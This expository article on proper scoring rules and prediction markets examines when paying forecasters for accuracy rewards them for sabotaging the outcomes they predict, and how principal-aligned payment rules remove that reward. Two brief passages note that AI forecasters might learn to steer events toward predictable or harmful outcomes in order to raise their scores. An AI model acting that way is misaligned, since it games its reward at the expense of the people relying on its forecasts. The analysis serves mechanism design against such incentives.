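# Prediction mechanisms that do not reward forecasters for harmful actions

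## How forecasters are paid, and the assumption that they cannot change the event

A prediction mechanism is a set of rules under which a person or organisation collects forecasts and pays for them. Weather services and risk analysts use such mechanisms with individual experts, while firms and exchanges use prediction markets, where crowds bet on future events. The party that pays, called the *principal* here, wants forecasters to look for good information and report what they believe, and usually pays for accuracy to encourage both. The theory behind such payments assumes that the forecaster cannot change what happens. If she can, paying for accuracy may also reward sabotage, since a forecaster who predicts a delay can make her forecast correct by causing one. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for *principal-aligned*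 rules, under which no forecaster gains by making outcomes worse for the principal.

### Scoring rules and honesty

A *scoring rule* is a formula S(r, i) that sets the payment to a forecaster who reports the probabilities r when outcome i occurs. If she believes the probabilities are p, her expected payment is the average of the possible payments, weighted by p. The rule is *proper* if no report earns more in expectation than the honest one, r = p, and *strictly proper* if every other report earns less. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea of a proper rule back at least to I. J. Good in 1952 and the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

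Plausible payment rules can fail this test. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r of rain, and the principal pays her r dollars if it rains and 1 − r dollars if it stays dry. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 dollars from reporting 1, so she exaggerates.

The quadratic rule, which goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, removes the temptation. It pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. A forecaster with belief p who reports r expects

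p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Her report appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and a loss otherwise. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected payment is 0.79 for reporting 0.7 and 0.75 for reporting 0.9. The loss grows with the square of the gap between her report and her belief, so a small misreport reduces her expected payment very little.

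This calculation treats the forecaster as *risk-neutral*, meaning that she values a gamble at its average payout and has no stake in the event beyond the payment. Forecasters are risk-neutral from here on unless stated otherwise. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) shows why this assumption matters in practice with the example of a car owner who has $20,000, or $10,000 if a hurricane destroys his car. He puts the chance of that at 1%. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to him after the hurricane as without it. He will therefore bet as if the chance were about 2%, and a principal who treats his bets as his beliefs will overestimate the probability he assigns to losing the car.

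### The convex representation

Honest reporting under the quadratic rule earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average. This is the rule's *expected-score function*, G(p): the expected payment of a forecaster who believes p and reports it. It equals 1 when she is certain either way and falls to 0.75 at p = 0.5. A curve that sags between its ends like this is convex, and every proper scoring rule has a convex G. The converse holds too. Any convex G yields a proper rule through the formula

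S(r, i) = G(r) + G′(r)·(e_i − r),

where e_i is the forecast that puts all probability on outcome i and G′(r) is the slope of G at r (its gradient, when there are several outcomes). If G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper. For two outcomes one can treat r as a single number. The quadratic rule then has G(r) = 1 − r + r² and G′(r) = 2r − 1, and putting 1 or 0 in place of e_i gives back the two payments above.

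*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) illustrates the formula by plotting G against the forecaster's belief. Her report r selects the straight line that touches the curve at r. The height of that line at each end of the plot is her payment if the corresponding outcome occurs, and its height at p is her expected payment if she believes p. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so no report can earn more than G(p) in expectation, and the honest report earns exactly that. Conversely, if a rule is proper, its G must be convex. For a fixed report, expected payment is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, G(p) is the height of the highest of these lines at p, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines is always convex.

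Gneiting and Raftery name the version of this theorem for a finite number of outcomes after John McCarthy and Leonard Savage. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general characterisation, in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery with the complete one.

McCarthy, better known as a computer scientist, was after more than honesty. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem in his 1956 paper: a business pays a weatherman, who can run experiments at some cost to himself, and wants him to run the ones the business would choose if it bore those costs. His solution was in effect to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the weather, at the odds that held before any experiment. (He also admitted that the mathematician Andrew Gleason had found an error in the paper, affecting the case of just two possible weathers,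 which he never went back to sort out.)

An example from Wang and Yu shows what selling the business to the forecaster means for a scoring rule. A commuter gets a value of 4 from taking a ride in any weather, 10 from walking on a clear day and 2 from walking in snow. If snow has probability p, the expected value of walking is 10 − 8p, so the ride is better when p exceeds 3/4. If the forecaster receives whatever the commuter gets by acting on her forecast, her expected-score function is the larger of 4 and 10 − 8p, which is convex but made of two straight pieces. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because the commuter walks whether the forecast is 0.2 or 0.5, so the forecaster loses nothing by reporting 0.2 when she believes 0.5.

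A proper rule stays proper if the principal adds any payment that depends only on the outcome, because the forecaster's report doesn't affect that payment. The side bet in McCarthy's solution is one such payment. On the plot, this adds a straight line to G, which tilts the curve without changing its curvature. The principal can therefore pay the forecaster more for one outcome than another without giving her any reason to lie.

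The curvature of G rewards forecasters for doing research, since with a flat G a study would not raise their expected payment. Suppose a forecaster under the quadratic rule starts at 0.5 and can run a study that will move her to 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. Her expected payment is 0.75 without the study and 0.91 after either result, so the study is worth up to 0.16 to her.

### Markets built from scoring rules

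Scoring several experts separately leaves the principal with several forecasts and no agreed way to combine them. Ordinary betting markets do combine opinions, but every bet needs someone willing to take the other side. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, joined the two in the *market scoring rule*. One current forecast stands in public. Anyone may replace it, and whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one:

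payment to trader t = S(r_t, i) − S(r_{t−1}, i).

A trader cannot control the previous forecast's score, which is subtracted from hers, so if she trades only once, she does best by setting the forecast to her own belief. If the rule is strictly proper, she expects a profit whenever she disagrees with the current forecast. If one trader moves the chance of rain from 0.5 to 0.7 and another brings it down to 0.6, the scores at 0.7 cancel and the principal pays the score at 0.6 minus the score at 0.5. The principal would pay the same total for a single trade from 0.5 to 0.6, or for a thousand trades that start and end at those points. As Hanson (2003) observed in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, the mechanism works as an ordinary scoring rule when few people trade. When many people trade, it works as an *automated market maker*, a program that always quotes prices and takes the other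 side of every trade.

Most of the literature uses Hanson's logarithmic version, in which the score is a constant plus b ln r_i, where r_i is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Traders usually meet it as a market in shares, each of which pays 1 if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. If q_i is the number of shares in outcome i that the market maker has sold, its cost function is

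C(q) = b ln(Σ_i exp(q_i / b)),

and a trader who takes the market from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i is the slope of C in that direction, exp(q_i / b) / Σ_j exp(q_j / b). The prices add up to 1, and one can read them as the market's current forecast.

The number b is the *liquidity parameter*. Suppose b = 100 and there are two outcomes with no shares sold, so both prices are 0.5. A trader who wants to raise the first price to 0.7 must buy 100 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 84.7 shares, at a total cost of 51.1. If the event happens, she receives 84.7 and makes a profit of 33.6. If it does not, she loses the 51.1. The scoring rule gives the same payments, 100 × ln(0.7/0.5) and 100 × ln(0.3/0.5), so the share market and the scoring rule are the same mechanism written in different ways. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she expects to make 8.2. With b = 1,000, these amounts are all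 ten times as large, so moving the price takes more money and being right earns more. The market maker's greatest possible loss also grows in proportion to b, and equals b ln n when n outcomes start at equal prices.

Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday does not change the market's estimate for Monday. He also proved that no other market scoring rule has this property when there are three or more outcomes.

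### The assumption and how it fails

Each of these calculations assumes that p stays the same whatever r the forecaster chooses. McCarthy stated this assumption in his 1956 paper, writing that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event". Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote this passage in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and add that most later work on scoring rules relies on the same assumption without stating it.

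Two standard examples illustrate how the assumption that forecasters cannot change the event can fail. One is a market on terrorist attacks in which some traders may be able to carry out an attack. The other is a company's internal market on a new product's launch date, in which some traders are building the product. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, attribute both examples to Shi and colleagues.

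The real case behind the terrorism example is the Policy Analysis Market, a project of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Hanson was among the people who worked on it. Traders were to bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. In July 2003 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as a market in terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Part of the objection was that people planning an attack could bet on it first and profit from carrying it out. Trading had not begun, so the episode doesn't show whether anyone would have done this.

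The product launch is probably the more useful example, because the people who know most about a launch date are often the people who can move it, and a missed deadline rarely looks like sabotage. Companies also have good reason to run such markets. Hanson reports that markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the official sales forecasts six times out of eight. Suppose the company uses the quadratic rule and an engineer gives an on-time launch a probability of 0.6. Her expected payment is 0.76. If she can make sure that the launch slips, she can report 0 and collect 1. Her forecast is then sincere and accurate, so checking her honesty or her track record will not catch her. The curvature of the rule, which rewards her for finding out the launch date, also rewards her for settling it. She would also collect 1 by guaranteeing an on-time launch, which the company would welcome. Whether the incentive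 does harm therefore depends on which outcomes the principal prefers and which ones the forecaster can bring about.

The engineer influences the event by acting on it directly. In the model of Shi and colleagues, as Boutilier describes it, experts report first and can then act to change the probabilities of the outcomes.

A forecaster can also change an event just by announcing a forecast, because other people react to it. A forecast whose announcement changes the probability of the event is called a *performative forecast*. For example, drivers who hear that a road will be jammed take another one. Boeken and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which health officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak is certain. The outbreak therefore never happens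 after a forecast above one half and always happens after any other forecast, so no forecast would be correct. In these cases the forecaster does nothing except report, so any harm she causes comes from her choice of what to report.

The remaining way a forecaster can change the event is by influencing the principal's decision. Suppose a television network wants to know how likely each of two shows is to reach ten million viewers, and it will air the more promising one. It is asking for *conditional forecasts*, which are predictions of what would happen if it took a given action, and the way it uses them to choose a show is its *decision rule*. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Othman and Sandholm with introducing this as a formal problem in 2010. Only one show can air, so nobody will observe how the other would have done, and the forecaster's report influences which of her forecasts the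 network can score. Chen and Kash assume that she cares which show airs only because it affects her score, but even then she may have reason to misreport.

Boutilier's forecaster cares about the decision as well as her payment. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise, and the local forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Her report cannot affect the weather, but it can affect where the ceremony is held. She may overstate the chance of rain to get the ceremony moved indoors, unless the payment for an accurate forecast is worth more to her than the booking.

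## Testing whether a payment rule rewards a harmful action

A designer can check whether a payment rule rewards harm before anyone makes a forecast. The designer ranks the possible outcomes by the principal's preference, then lists the actions the forecaster could take to change the outcomes' probabilities and what each would cost her. For each harmful action, the designer compares this cost with the amount the action would add to the forecaster's expected payment. If any harmful action would add more than it costs, the rule rewards harm.

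When there are two outcomes, the designer only needs to rank them to tell whether an action is harmful, because an action can only make the better one more or less likely. With three or more, an action might shift probability from both the best and the worst outcome to one in the middle. Whether that harms the principal depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, so the designer also needs to give the outcomes numerical values.

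### Acting after the report and planning ahead

The gain depends on whether the forecaster already has the action in mind when she reports. Suppose that she does not. She reports r, and only later notices that she could change the probability of the good outcome from p to p′. It is too late to change her report, so the action only affects how likely she is to receive each of the two payments. It adds

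(p′ − p) × [S(r, good) − S(r, bad)]

to her expected payment. The term in brackets is the *pay gap* between the outcomes. A harmful action makes p′ smaller than p, so it pays when the gap is negative, meaning that a forecaster who has reported r earns more from the bad outcome than from the good one.

If the forecaster plans her action before she reports, she can report the probability p′ that the action will produce. A proper rule pays her most, in expectation, for that report, and her expected payment is G(p′). Her expected gain over doing nothing and honestly reporting p is therefore G(p′) − G(p). Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, prove the underlying point for workers who forecast when they will do a job. Whatever a worker plans to do, she earns most by declaring that plan honestly.

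A forecaster knows that a project will succeed with probability 0.3, and she can make it fail. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.3 pays her 0.51 if the project succeeds and 0.91 if it fails, for an average of 0.79. The pay gap (success minus failure) is −0.40. If she sabotages the project after reporting 0.3, she is certain to receive 0.91, a gain of 0.12. If she plans the sabotage before reporting, she reports 0 and receives 1.00, a gain of 0.21. The extra 0.09 comes from the more accurate forecast. She is therefore deterred only if sabotage would cost her more than 0.21.

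If a forecaster reports honestly and learns nothing new after reporting, planning an action before the report always gains her at least as much as deciding on it afterwards, because the line that touches G at p never rises above the curve. Planning can even produce a gain when deciding afterwards produces a loss. The engineer in the previous section, who gave an on-time launch a probability of 0.6, would receive 0.84 for an on-time launch and 0.64 for a late one. She would lose 0.12 by causing a delay after reporting 0.6, but gain 0.24 by planning the delay and reporting 0. A designer who looked only at the gap between the two payments would wrongly conclude that the engineer had good reason to keep the launch on time.

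Her case also shows why the list of actions should include drastic ones. If she could reduce the chance of an on-time launch only to 0.5, her expected payment would fall from 0.76 to 0.75, even if she changed her report to match. Sabotage raises her expected payment only if it reduces the probability below 0.4.

The designer needs to compute both gains, because the project's chance of success can change between the report and the outcome. If nothing happened in that time, the second gain would be enough. But suppose that the forecaster reports 0.3 and the project then recovers, so that its chance of success rises to 0.9. Her possible payments are still 0.51 and 0.91, and sabotage now raises her expected payment from 0.55 to 0.91, a gain of 0.36. If sabotage costs her 0.25, that was enough to deter her on the day she reported, but it no longer is.

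### The logarithmic rule

With b = 1 and its constant left out, the logarithmic rule pays ln r if the project succeeds and ln(1 − r) if it fails. These are the figures for the same project under this rule.

| What the forecaster does | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.3 and leaves the project alone | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| Reports 0.3, then sabotages the project | 0.91 | −0.36 |
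| Plans the sabotage and reports 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gain from sabotage after the report | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Gain from planned sabotage | 0.21 | 0.61 |

The pay gap is now ln(r / (1 − r)). It is −0.85 at a report of 0.3, −4.6 at 0.01 and −6.9 at 0.001, and it falls without limit as r approaches 0. Under the quadratic rule the gap is 2r − 1, which never falls below −1.

An honest forecaster who has learned nothing new since reporting cannot exploit a very large gap between the payments, because she reports a tiny probability only when the project is already very likely to fail. If she reports 0.01, sabotage afterward gains her 0.046. Across all beliefs, that gain never exceeds about 0.28, and the gain from planning sabotage before she reports never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. These limits can fail if she learns something after reporting. If she gave a project a chance of 0.001 and it recovers to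 0.5, sabotage gains her about 3.5, and a lower report would have made the gain larger. No fixed cost of sabotage is therefore high enough to deter it after every possible report. The principal could cap the gap at 4.6 by refusing reports below 0.01 or above 0.99, but then could not distinguish a forecast of one in a hundred from a forecast of one in a million.

### Why no strictly proper rule is neutral

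Both rules fail the test if sabotage is cheap. No strictly proper rule can be *neutral*, that is, keep the forecaster's expected payment the same whatever she does to the event.

If no planned action changes the forecaster's expected payment, then G(p′) = G(p) for every pair of probabilities, so G is constant. But a strictly proper rule has a strictly convex G, which cannot be constant because the curve lies below the straight line joining any two of its points. So there are two probabilities with G(p′) greater than G(p), and a forecaster who believes p and can bring about p′ for free gains by doing so.

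The argument extends to any belief p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the forecaster can raise or lower the event's probability by h, where p + h and p − h are both between 0 and 1. The average of G(p + h) and G(p − h) is greater than G(p), so at least one of these changes must increase the forecaster's expected payment.

Under any proper rule, a study that is equally likely to move a forecaster's belief up or down by h is worth the average of what she would gain by pushing the event's probability up or down by h. Under the quadratic rule, that average is exactly h². The study in the previous section, which moved a forecaster from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9, was therefore worth 0.4², or 0.16, to her. If a principal eliminated the gain from both pushes, the forecaster would also gain nothing from the study.

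The only neutral rule is a fixed fee, which gives the forecaster no reason to look anything up. But the proof does not rule out a strictly proper rule under which the forecaster can profit only by pushing towards the outcome the principal wants. With two outcomes, a suitable bonus for the good outcome can achieve this, but with three or more, what bonuses can do is limited.

### Why symmetric rules favour certainty

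The quadratic and logarithmic rules are *symmetric*, meaning that if the designer swaps the names of the outcomes, the payments swap with them. *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that a designer who uses a symmetric rule does not have to decide which outcomes are better, which can be very hard when there are many. But the forecaster's incentives then have no connection to the principal's preferences.

With two outcomes, symmetry means that G(p) = G(1 − p). If the forecaster can move the probability from p to some p′ further from one half, in either direction, then p lies between p′ and 1 − p′. G has the same value at both of those points and, because it is strictly convex, a lower value at p, so the move raises her expected payment. Starting from 0.3 under the quadratic rule, she gains 0.21 by making either failure or success certain. Which one she prefers depends entirely on the costs, and wrecking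 a project usually costs much less than rescuing it.

By the same reasoning, a forecaster lowers her expected payment if she moves the probability of an event towards one half. Suppose that a project has a 0.1 chance of success and the forecaster could raise it to 0.5 with extra work. The principal would presumably want her to do so, but the forecaster's expected payment under the quadratic rule would fall from 0.91 to 0.75. A symmetric rule can therefore do harm even without sabotage, because it gives forecasters a reason not to help a failing project.

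With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic rule's expected-score function is the constant minus b times the entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a distribution is. The forecaster therefore gains from anything that makes the outcome more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules*, a paper about AI forecasters, names inflation, crime and health care as areas where a push towards predictability could do damage.

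That paper goes too far in attributing the preference for extreme outcomes to all strictly proper rules. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the accurate version for two outcomes: every strictly proper rule favours honest forecasts near 0, near 1, or both, over forecasts closer to the middle. It also uses a rule that favours only the end near 1, with G(p) = (2/K)e^(Kp). With K = 1, an honest forecaster expects a payment of 2.00 if failure is certain, 2.70 if success has probability 0.3, and 5.44 if success is certain. Planning sabotage when the probability is 0.3 would therefore reduce her expected payment by 0.70. Oesterheld and colleagues introduced the rule to keep forecasts accurate when announcing them changes the event, but it also shows that a rule can be strictly proper without rewarding certainty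 in both directions.

### Cost, detection and penalties

So far these comparisons have mostly ignored that sabotage takes effort, may fail, and can lead to people losing their jobs. Most employees would also never consider it. But an incentive can affect behaviour even if nobody decides to act on it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes three ways bad incentives affect forecasters: some respond to them deliberately, some happen to behave as the incentives reward and so rise to the top of the rankings, and some treat their scores as feedback and learn the behaviour without noticing. The paper is about distorted reports, but selection and learning could spread harmful actions in the same way. For AI forecasters, *Joint Scoring Rules* lists similar routes, including competition between models and behaviour learned from historical data that carries over to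 a setting where the model has influence.

To include costs in the test, suppose an action costs the forecaster c, and she has a probability d of being caught and losing F. She then profits only if her gain exceeds c + dF. Oka and colleagues handle cost in much the same way, by adding the forecaster's own value for each action to her score. They also prove that if α is the most the mechanism can pay her, she will never give up more than α of that value for the sake of her payment. This gives the designer a safety margin, because if all payments lie between 0 and α, an action that costs her more than α cannot be profitable, whatever she reported and whatever news has arrived since. Payments under the plain logarithmic rule have no such limit.

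Paying forecasters less weakens their incentive to sabotage the project, but it also weakens their incentive to do research. If the principal multiplies the quadratic rule by $10,000, a forecaster gains $2,100 from planned sabotage and $1,600 from the study that was worth 0.16 before scaling. If he multiplies it by $100, those gains fall to $21 and $16. Few people would wreck a project for $21, but few would do much research for $16. Raising the payments does not make sabotage harder or riskier, so a rule that is safe in a small trial may become unsafe once the principal pays enough to attract real effort.

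The forecaster also gains less if sabotage might fail. Suppose an attempt works half the time and otherwise changes nothing. If she must report before she knows whether it has worked, she reports 0.15 and gains 0.08. If she can wait, she reports 0 if it worked and 0.3 if it failed, and her expected gain is 0.105, half of what certain sabotage would earn her. An early reporting deadline therefore protects the principal a little.

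Penalties can deter a single, distinct act. If the principal has a one-in-ten chance of catching the saboteur, the penalty must exceed 2.1 to outweigh a gain of 0.21. That is more than twice the highest payment the quadratic rule can make, but dismissal may well be a large enough penalty. If the chance is one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 21.

Penalties work less well when a forecaster can do a little harm at a time. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies forecasters who face an audit and whose forecasts influence the event being predicted. The audit is more likely to catch them the further their report is from the true probability, so a tiny distortion is almost safe. In both of the paper's models of this influence, larger penalties reduce the distortion under any strictly proper rule, but no finite penalty makes honest reporting optimal when the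 true probability is between 0 and 1, except at exactly one half.

Gradual sabotage follows the same pattern. Suppose the forecaster can reduce the project's 0.3 chance of success by any amount x, at no cost, and her expected penalty is kx². Under the quadratic rule, she gains 0.4x + x² before the penalty by planning this reduction. If k is above about 1.7, her best choice is x = 0.2/(k − 1). She lowers the chance of success by five percentage points when k = 5 and by one when k = 21, but no value of k brings x to zero. To stop her completely, the expected penalty would have to be more than 0.4x however small x was. The auditors would therefore need to be good at noticing slightly slow work, which is the hardest thing for them to prove.

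Chan also makes honesty exactly optimal by paying a fixed salary and leaving the incentive entirely to the audit. This removes the reward for research and makes the scheme depend on a difficult audit. As Chan acknowledges, the model assumes that the audit can respond to the distance between the report and the true probability, but a wrong forecast may look just as plausible as a right one. It is also unclear how to penalize an algorithm. Auditing for sabotage is difficult for a related reason. The saboteur's forecast is accurate, so the evidence has to come from what she did to the project.

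A designer who relies on costs and penalties needs to know the cheapest harmful action open to each forecaster, how far it would move the probabilities, how likely she is to get caught, and what else she stands to gain or lose. In the basic model of Shi and colleagues, forecasters care only about what the mechanism pays them. Boutilier studied forecasters with a stake in the principal's decision and found that a principal who knows that stake exactly can correct for it. A principal who knows it only roughly can limit the incentive to misreport, but cannot in general remove it.

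Outside stakes matter just as much for sabotage. If the forecaster expects a promotion worth 0.5 to her when the project succeeds, sabotaging it costs her 0.15 on average, and her planned gain under the quadratic rule falls from 0.21 to 0.06. If she has instead made a bet elsewhere that pays her 0.5 when the project fails, her gain rises to 0.36. The principal probably knows about the promotion but may be unable to find out about the bet.

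## Building a scoring rule that follows the principal's preferences

A designer who does not want to depend on costs and penalties can change the payments, so that a harmful action lowers the forecaster's expected payment. Shi and colleagues worked out which proper rules have this property. Their principal attaches a *utility* u_i to each outcome i, a number that measures how much he values it. If the outcomes have probabilities p, his expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by p:

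u·p = p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + … + p_nu_n.

The forecaster reports r and may then act, changing the probabilities from p to p′. A proper rule is principal-aligned if no action that lowers the principal's expected utility raises the forecaster's expected payment. This must hold for any report and any probabilities at the time she acts, so that news arriving after the report cannot create a reward for sabotage.

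*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (Cai, Mahdian and colleagues, 2013) describes principal-aligned rules as ones that encourage beneficial actions. The definition above is slightly weaker, because a fixed fee also satisfies it. It is hard to keep a rule aligned while paying more for better information.

The definition concerns actions that follow the report, but it also rules out any gain from planned sabotage. Write S(r; p) for the expected payment of a forecaster who reports r when the probabilities are p. If she plans to worsen the probabilities from p to p′ and reports p′, she expects

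G(p′) = S(p′; p′) ≤ S(p′; p) ≤ G(p).

The left-hand inequality is the alignment condition, under which making things worse after reporting p′ cannot raise her payment. The right-hand inequality holds because the rule is proper. She therefore does at least as well by leaving the project alone and reporting p. A designer who makes the rule safe after every report doesn't need to check planned actions separately.

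### A bonus for the good outcome

With two outcomes, alignment depends only on how much more the rule pays for the good outcome than for the bad one. In a proper rule built from G, this difference is G′(r), where r is the reported probability of the good outcome. The rule is therefore aligned if G′(r) is never negative. Because G is convex, G′ is lowest at r = 0, so the designer only has to check its sign there.

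The quadratic rule has a slope of 2r − 1, which is −1 at r = 0. Adding 1 to the payment for the good outcome raises the slope by 1 everywhere. The forecaster now receives 2 − (1 − r)² if the project succeeds and 1 − r² if it fails, and

G(r) = 1 + r².

The slope is 2r, so the rule is aligned. It is still strictly proper, because the bonus depends only on the outcome.

A forecaster who gives the project a 0.3 chance of success now expects a payment of 1.09. She would receive 1.00 if she reported 0 and then sabotaged the project, or 0.91 if she reported 0.3 and then sabotaged it. The bonus also removes the quadratic rule's penalty for helping a failing project. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 now increases her expected payment from 1.01 to 1.25.

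The bonus does not change the reward for research. The study that moves a forecaster's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 is still worth 0.16 to her.

With a bonus of exactly 1, a forecaster who has reported 0 receives 1.00 whether the project succeeds or fails, so a small bribe could make her sabotage a project that had recovered. A bonus of k makes success worth at least k − 1 more to her than failure, whatever she reported. If she might hold an outside bet that pays 0.5 when the project fails, a bonus of 1.5 offsets it.

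The designer can pay a smaller bonus if sabotage is costly. Suppose every act of sabotage costs the forecaster at least 0.04. With a bonus of k below 1, the most she can gain from planned sabotage, before this cost, is (1 − k)²/4. A bonus of 0.6 is therefore enough, because it limits her gain to 0.04. If the project might recover after she reports, the most she can gain is 1 − k, and the bonus has to be 0.96. Costs may even make the bonus unnecessary. In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) model two employees who trade in a quadratic market on their own project. When the difference in cost between hard work and loafing is within a certain range, the employees trade truthfully and work just as they would have without the market.

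The bonus also raises the largest possible payment from 1 to 2. A principal who cannot pay more than 1 has to halve every payment, which reduces the value of the study to 0.08. This may be acceptable with a single forecaster, but Shi and colleagues prove that alignment can become much more expensive as the number of forecasters grows.

### Why the logarithmic rule resists the bonus

Under the logarithmic rule with b = 1, a bonus of k changes the pay gap to k + ln(r / (1 − r)), so the good outcome pays more only for reports above 1/(1 + e^k). That threshold is about 0.01 for a bonus of 4.6 and about 0.001 for a bonus of 6.9, and no finite bonus lowers it to zero.

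The bonus makes planned sabotage almost worthless. A forecaster can gain at most ln(1 + e^(−k)) from it, which is 0.0067 when k = 5. But if she reports a 0.0001 chance of success and the project then recovers to an even chance, sabotage still raises her expected score by about 2.1.

If the principal treats every report below 0.01 as 0.01, a bonus of ln 99, or about 4.6, makes the rule aligned. He needs no upper limit on reports, because scoring success far above failure does no harm here. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) find the same condition in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, where they score predictions of completion times. A correction that depends only on the outcome works if the designer can bound the slope of G.

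Another option is to use a logarithm only in the payment for failure. The rule pays r if the project succeeds and r + ln(1 − r) if it fails. A forecaster with belief p expects r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is highest at r = p, so the rule is strictly proper. Success pays −ln(1 − r) more than failure, and this difference is never negative, so failure never pays more. As under the ordinary logarithmic rule, there is no limit to how much a forecaster can lose by being nearly certain of success and wrong.

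### Three or more outcomes

Suppose a project can end in cancellation, late delivery or delivery on time, and the principal values these at 0, 1 and 2. The forecaster can take any action, so she can move probability between the outcomes however she likes.

A bonus for better outcomes does not solve the problem here. For several outcomes, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives the quadratic rule as 2r_i minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities, where r_i is the probability reported for the outcome that occurs. An honest forecaster's expected score is then the sum of the squares of her probabilities. With a bonus of k for each unit of the principal's utility, she expects 0.5 + k if cancellation and on-time delivery are equally likely. If she can instead make the project arrive late with probability 0.99 and end in cancellation otherwise,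 she expects 0.98 + 0.99k. This action harms the principal, whose expected utility falls from 1 to 0.99, and k must be more than 48 to deter it. If she can reduce the chance of cancellation to 0.001, k must be about 500.

A slightly harmful action costs the forecaster only a small part of her bonus, however much it improves the accuracy of her forecast. With two outcomes this could not happen, because any change in the probability of success changes the principal's expected utility in proportion.

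To find the rules that do work, fix a report r and compare two distributions with the same expected utility. The forecaster must expect the same payment from both. If one paid more, she could move to it, make it very slightly worse for the principal, and still come out ahead. An even chance of cancellation and on-time delivery has the same expected utility as certain late delivery. The payment for late delivery must therefore be exactly halfway between the other two payments. In general, the payments for a given report must lie on a straight line when plotted against the principal's utility:

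S(r, i) = a(r) + c(r)u_i.

The slope c(r) cannot be negative, or the forecaster would gain by lowering his utility.

Her expected payment is then a(r) + c(r)(u·p), which depends on p only through the principal's expected utility. Under a proper rule, G(p) is the highest of these lines, taken over all reports. The upper edge of a family of lines that never slope down is a convex curve that never falls, so

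G(p) = g(u·p), with g convex and never decreasing.

Conversely, any such g produces an aligned proper rule. If m = u·r is the expected utility implied by the report, the payments are

S(r, i) = g(m) + g′(m)(u_i − m).

Under this rule, a forecaster with belief p expects a payment of g(m) + g′(m)(u·p − m). As a function of u·p, this is a line tangent to the convex curve g at m, so an honest report is again the best one. The line never slopes down, so lowering u·p never raises her expected payment.

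No rule of this form is strictly proper for the whole distribution. The beliefs (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), which list the probabilities of cancellation, late delivery and on-time delivery, both have an expected utility of 1. So does the belief halfway between them, (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which means G equals g(1) at all three. If the rule were strictly proper, G would be strictly convex, and its value at the halfway point would be lower than g(1). A forecaster who believes (0.5, 0, 0.5) can report (0, 1, 0) without lowering their expected score.

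For any utilities over three or more outcomes, there is a straight line of distributions with the same expected utility, and G is flat along it.

Asking a simpler question does not avoid the problem either. Suppose the principal asks only whether the project will arrive on time, and uses the two-outcome rule with G(r) = 1 + r². A forecaster who follows a safe plan that is certain to deliver late expects a payment of 1. If she switches to a reckless plan that delivers on time with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends in cancellation, her expected payment rises to 1.16, while the principal's expected utility falls from 1 to 0.8. The rule is aligned only for a principal who considers a late project and a cancelled one equally bad.

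The impossibility depends on the principal ranking distributions by expected utility. Cai and colleagues study auctions for discount coupons in which consumers' welfare can be a convex function of the probability that they will buy. If that function is p², showing 50 consumers a coupon they will certainly buy and 50 others a coupon they will certainly refuse produces a total welfare of 50, while showing all 100 a coupon that each buys with probability one half produces only 25. A principal who values certainty like this could set G equal to his welfare function. If it is strictly convex, the rule is strictly proper, and a planned action that lowers his welfare lowers the forecaster's expected payment by the same amount. The protection can still fail if news arrives after the report, because her expected payment is then linear in the probabilities while his welfare is not.

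### What the principal can still learn

If g is strictly convex, the forecaster does best only by reporting a distribution with the correct expected utility, so the principal can ask for the expected utility directly. For the project with utilities 0, 1 and 2, he could use g(m) = 4 + m², which pays 4 + 2m·u_i − m² to a forecaster who reports an expected utility of m.

| Reported expected utility | Payment if cancelled | Payment if late | Payment if on time |
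|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 7.75 |
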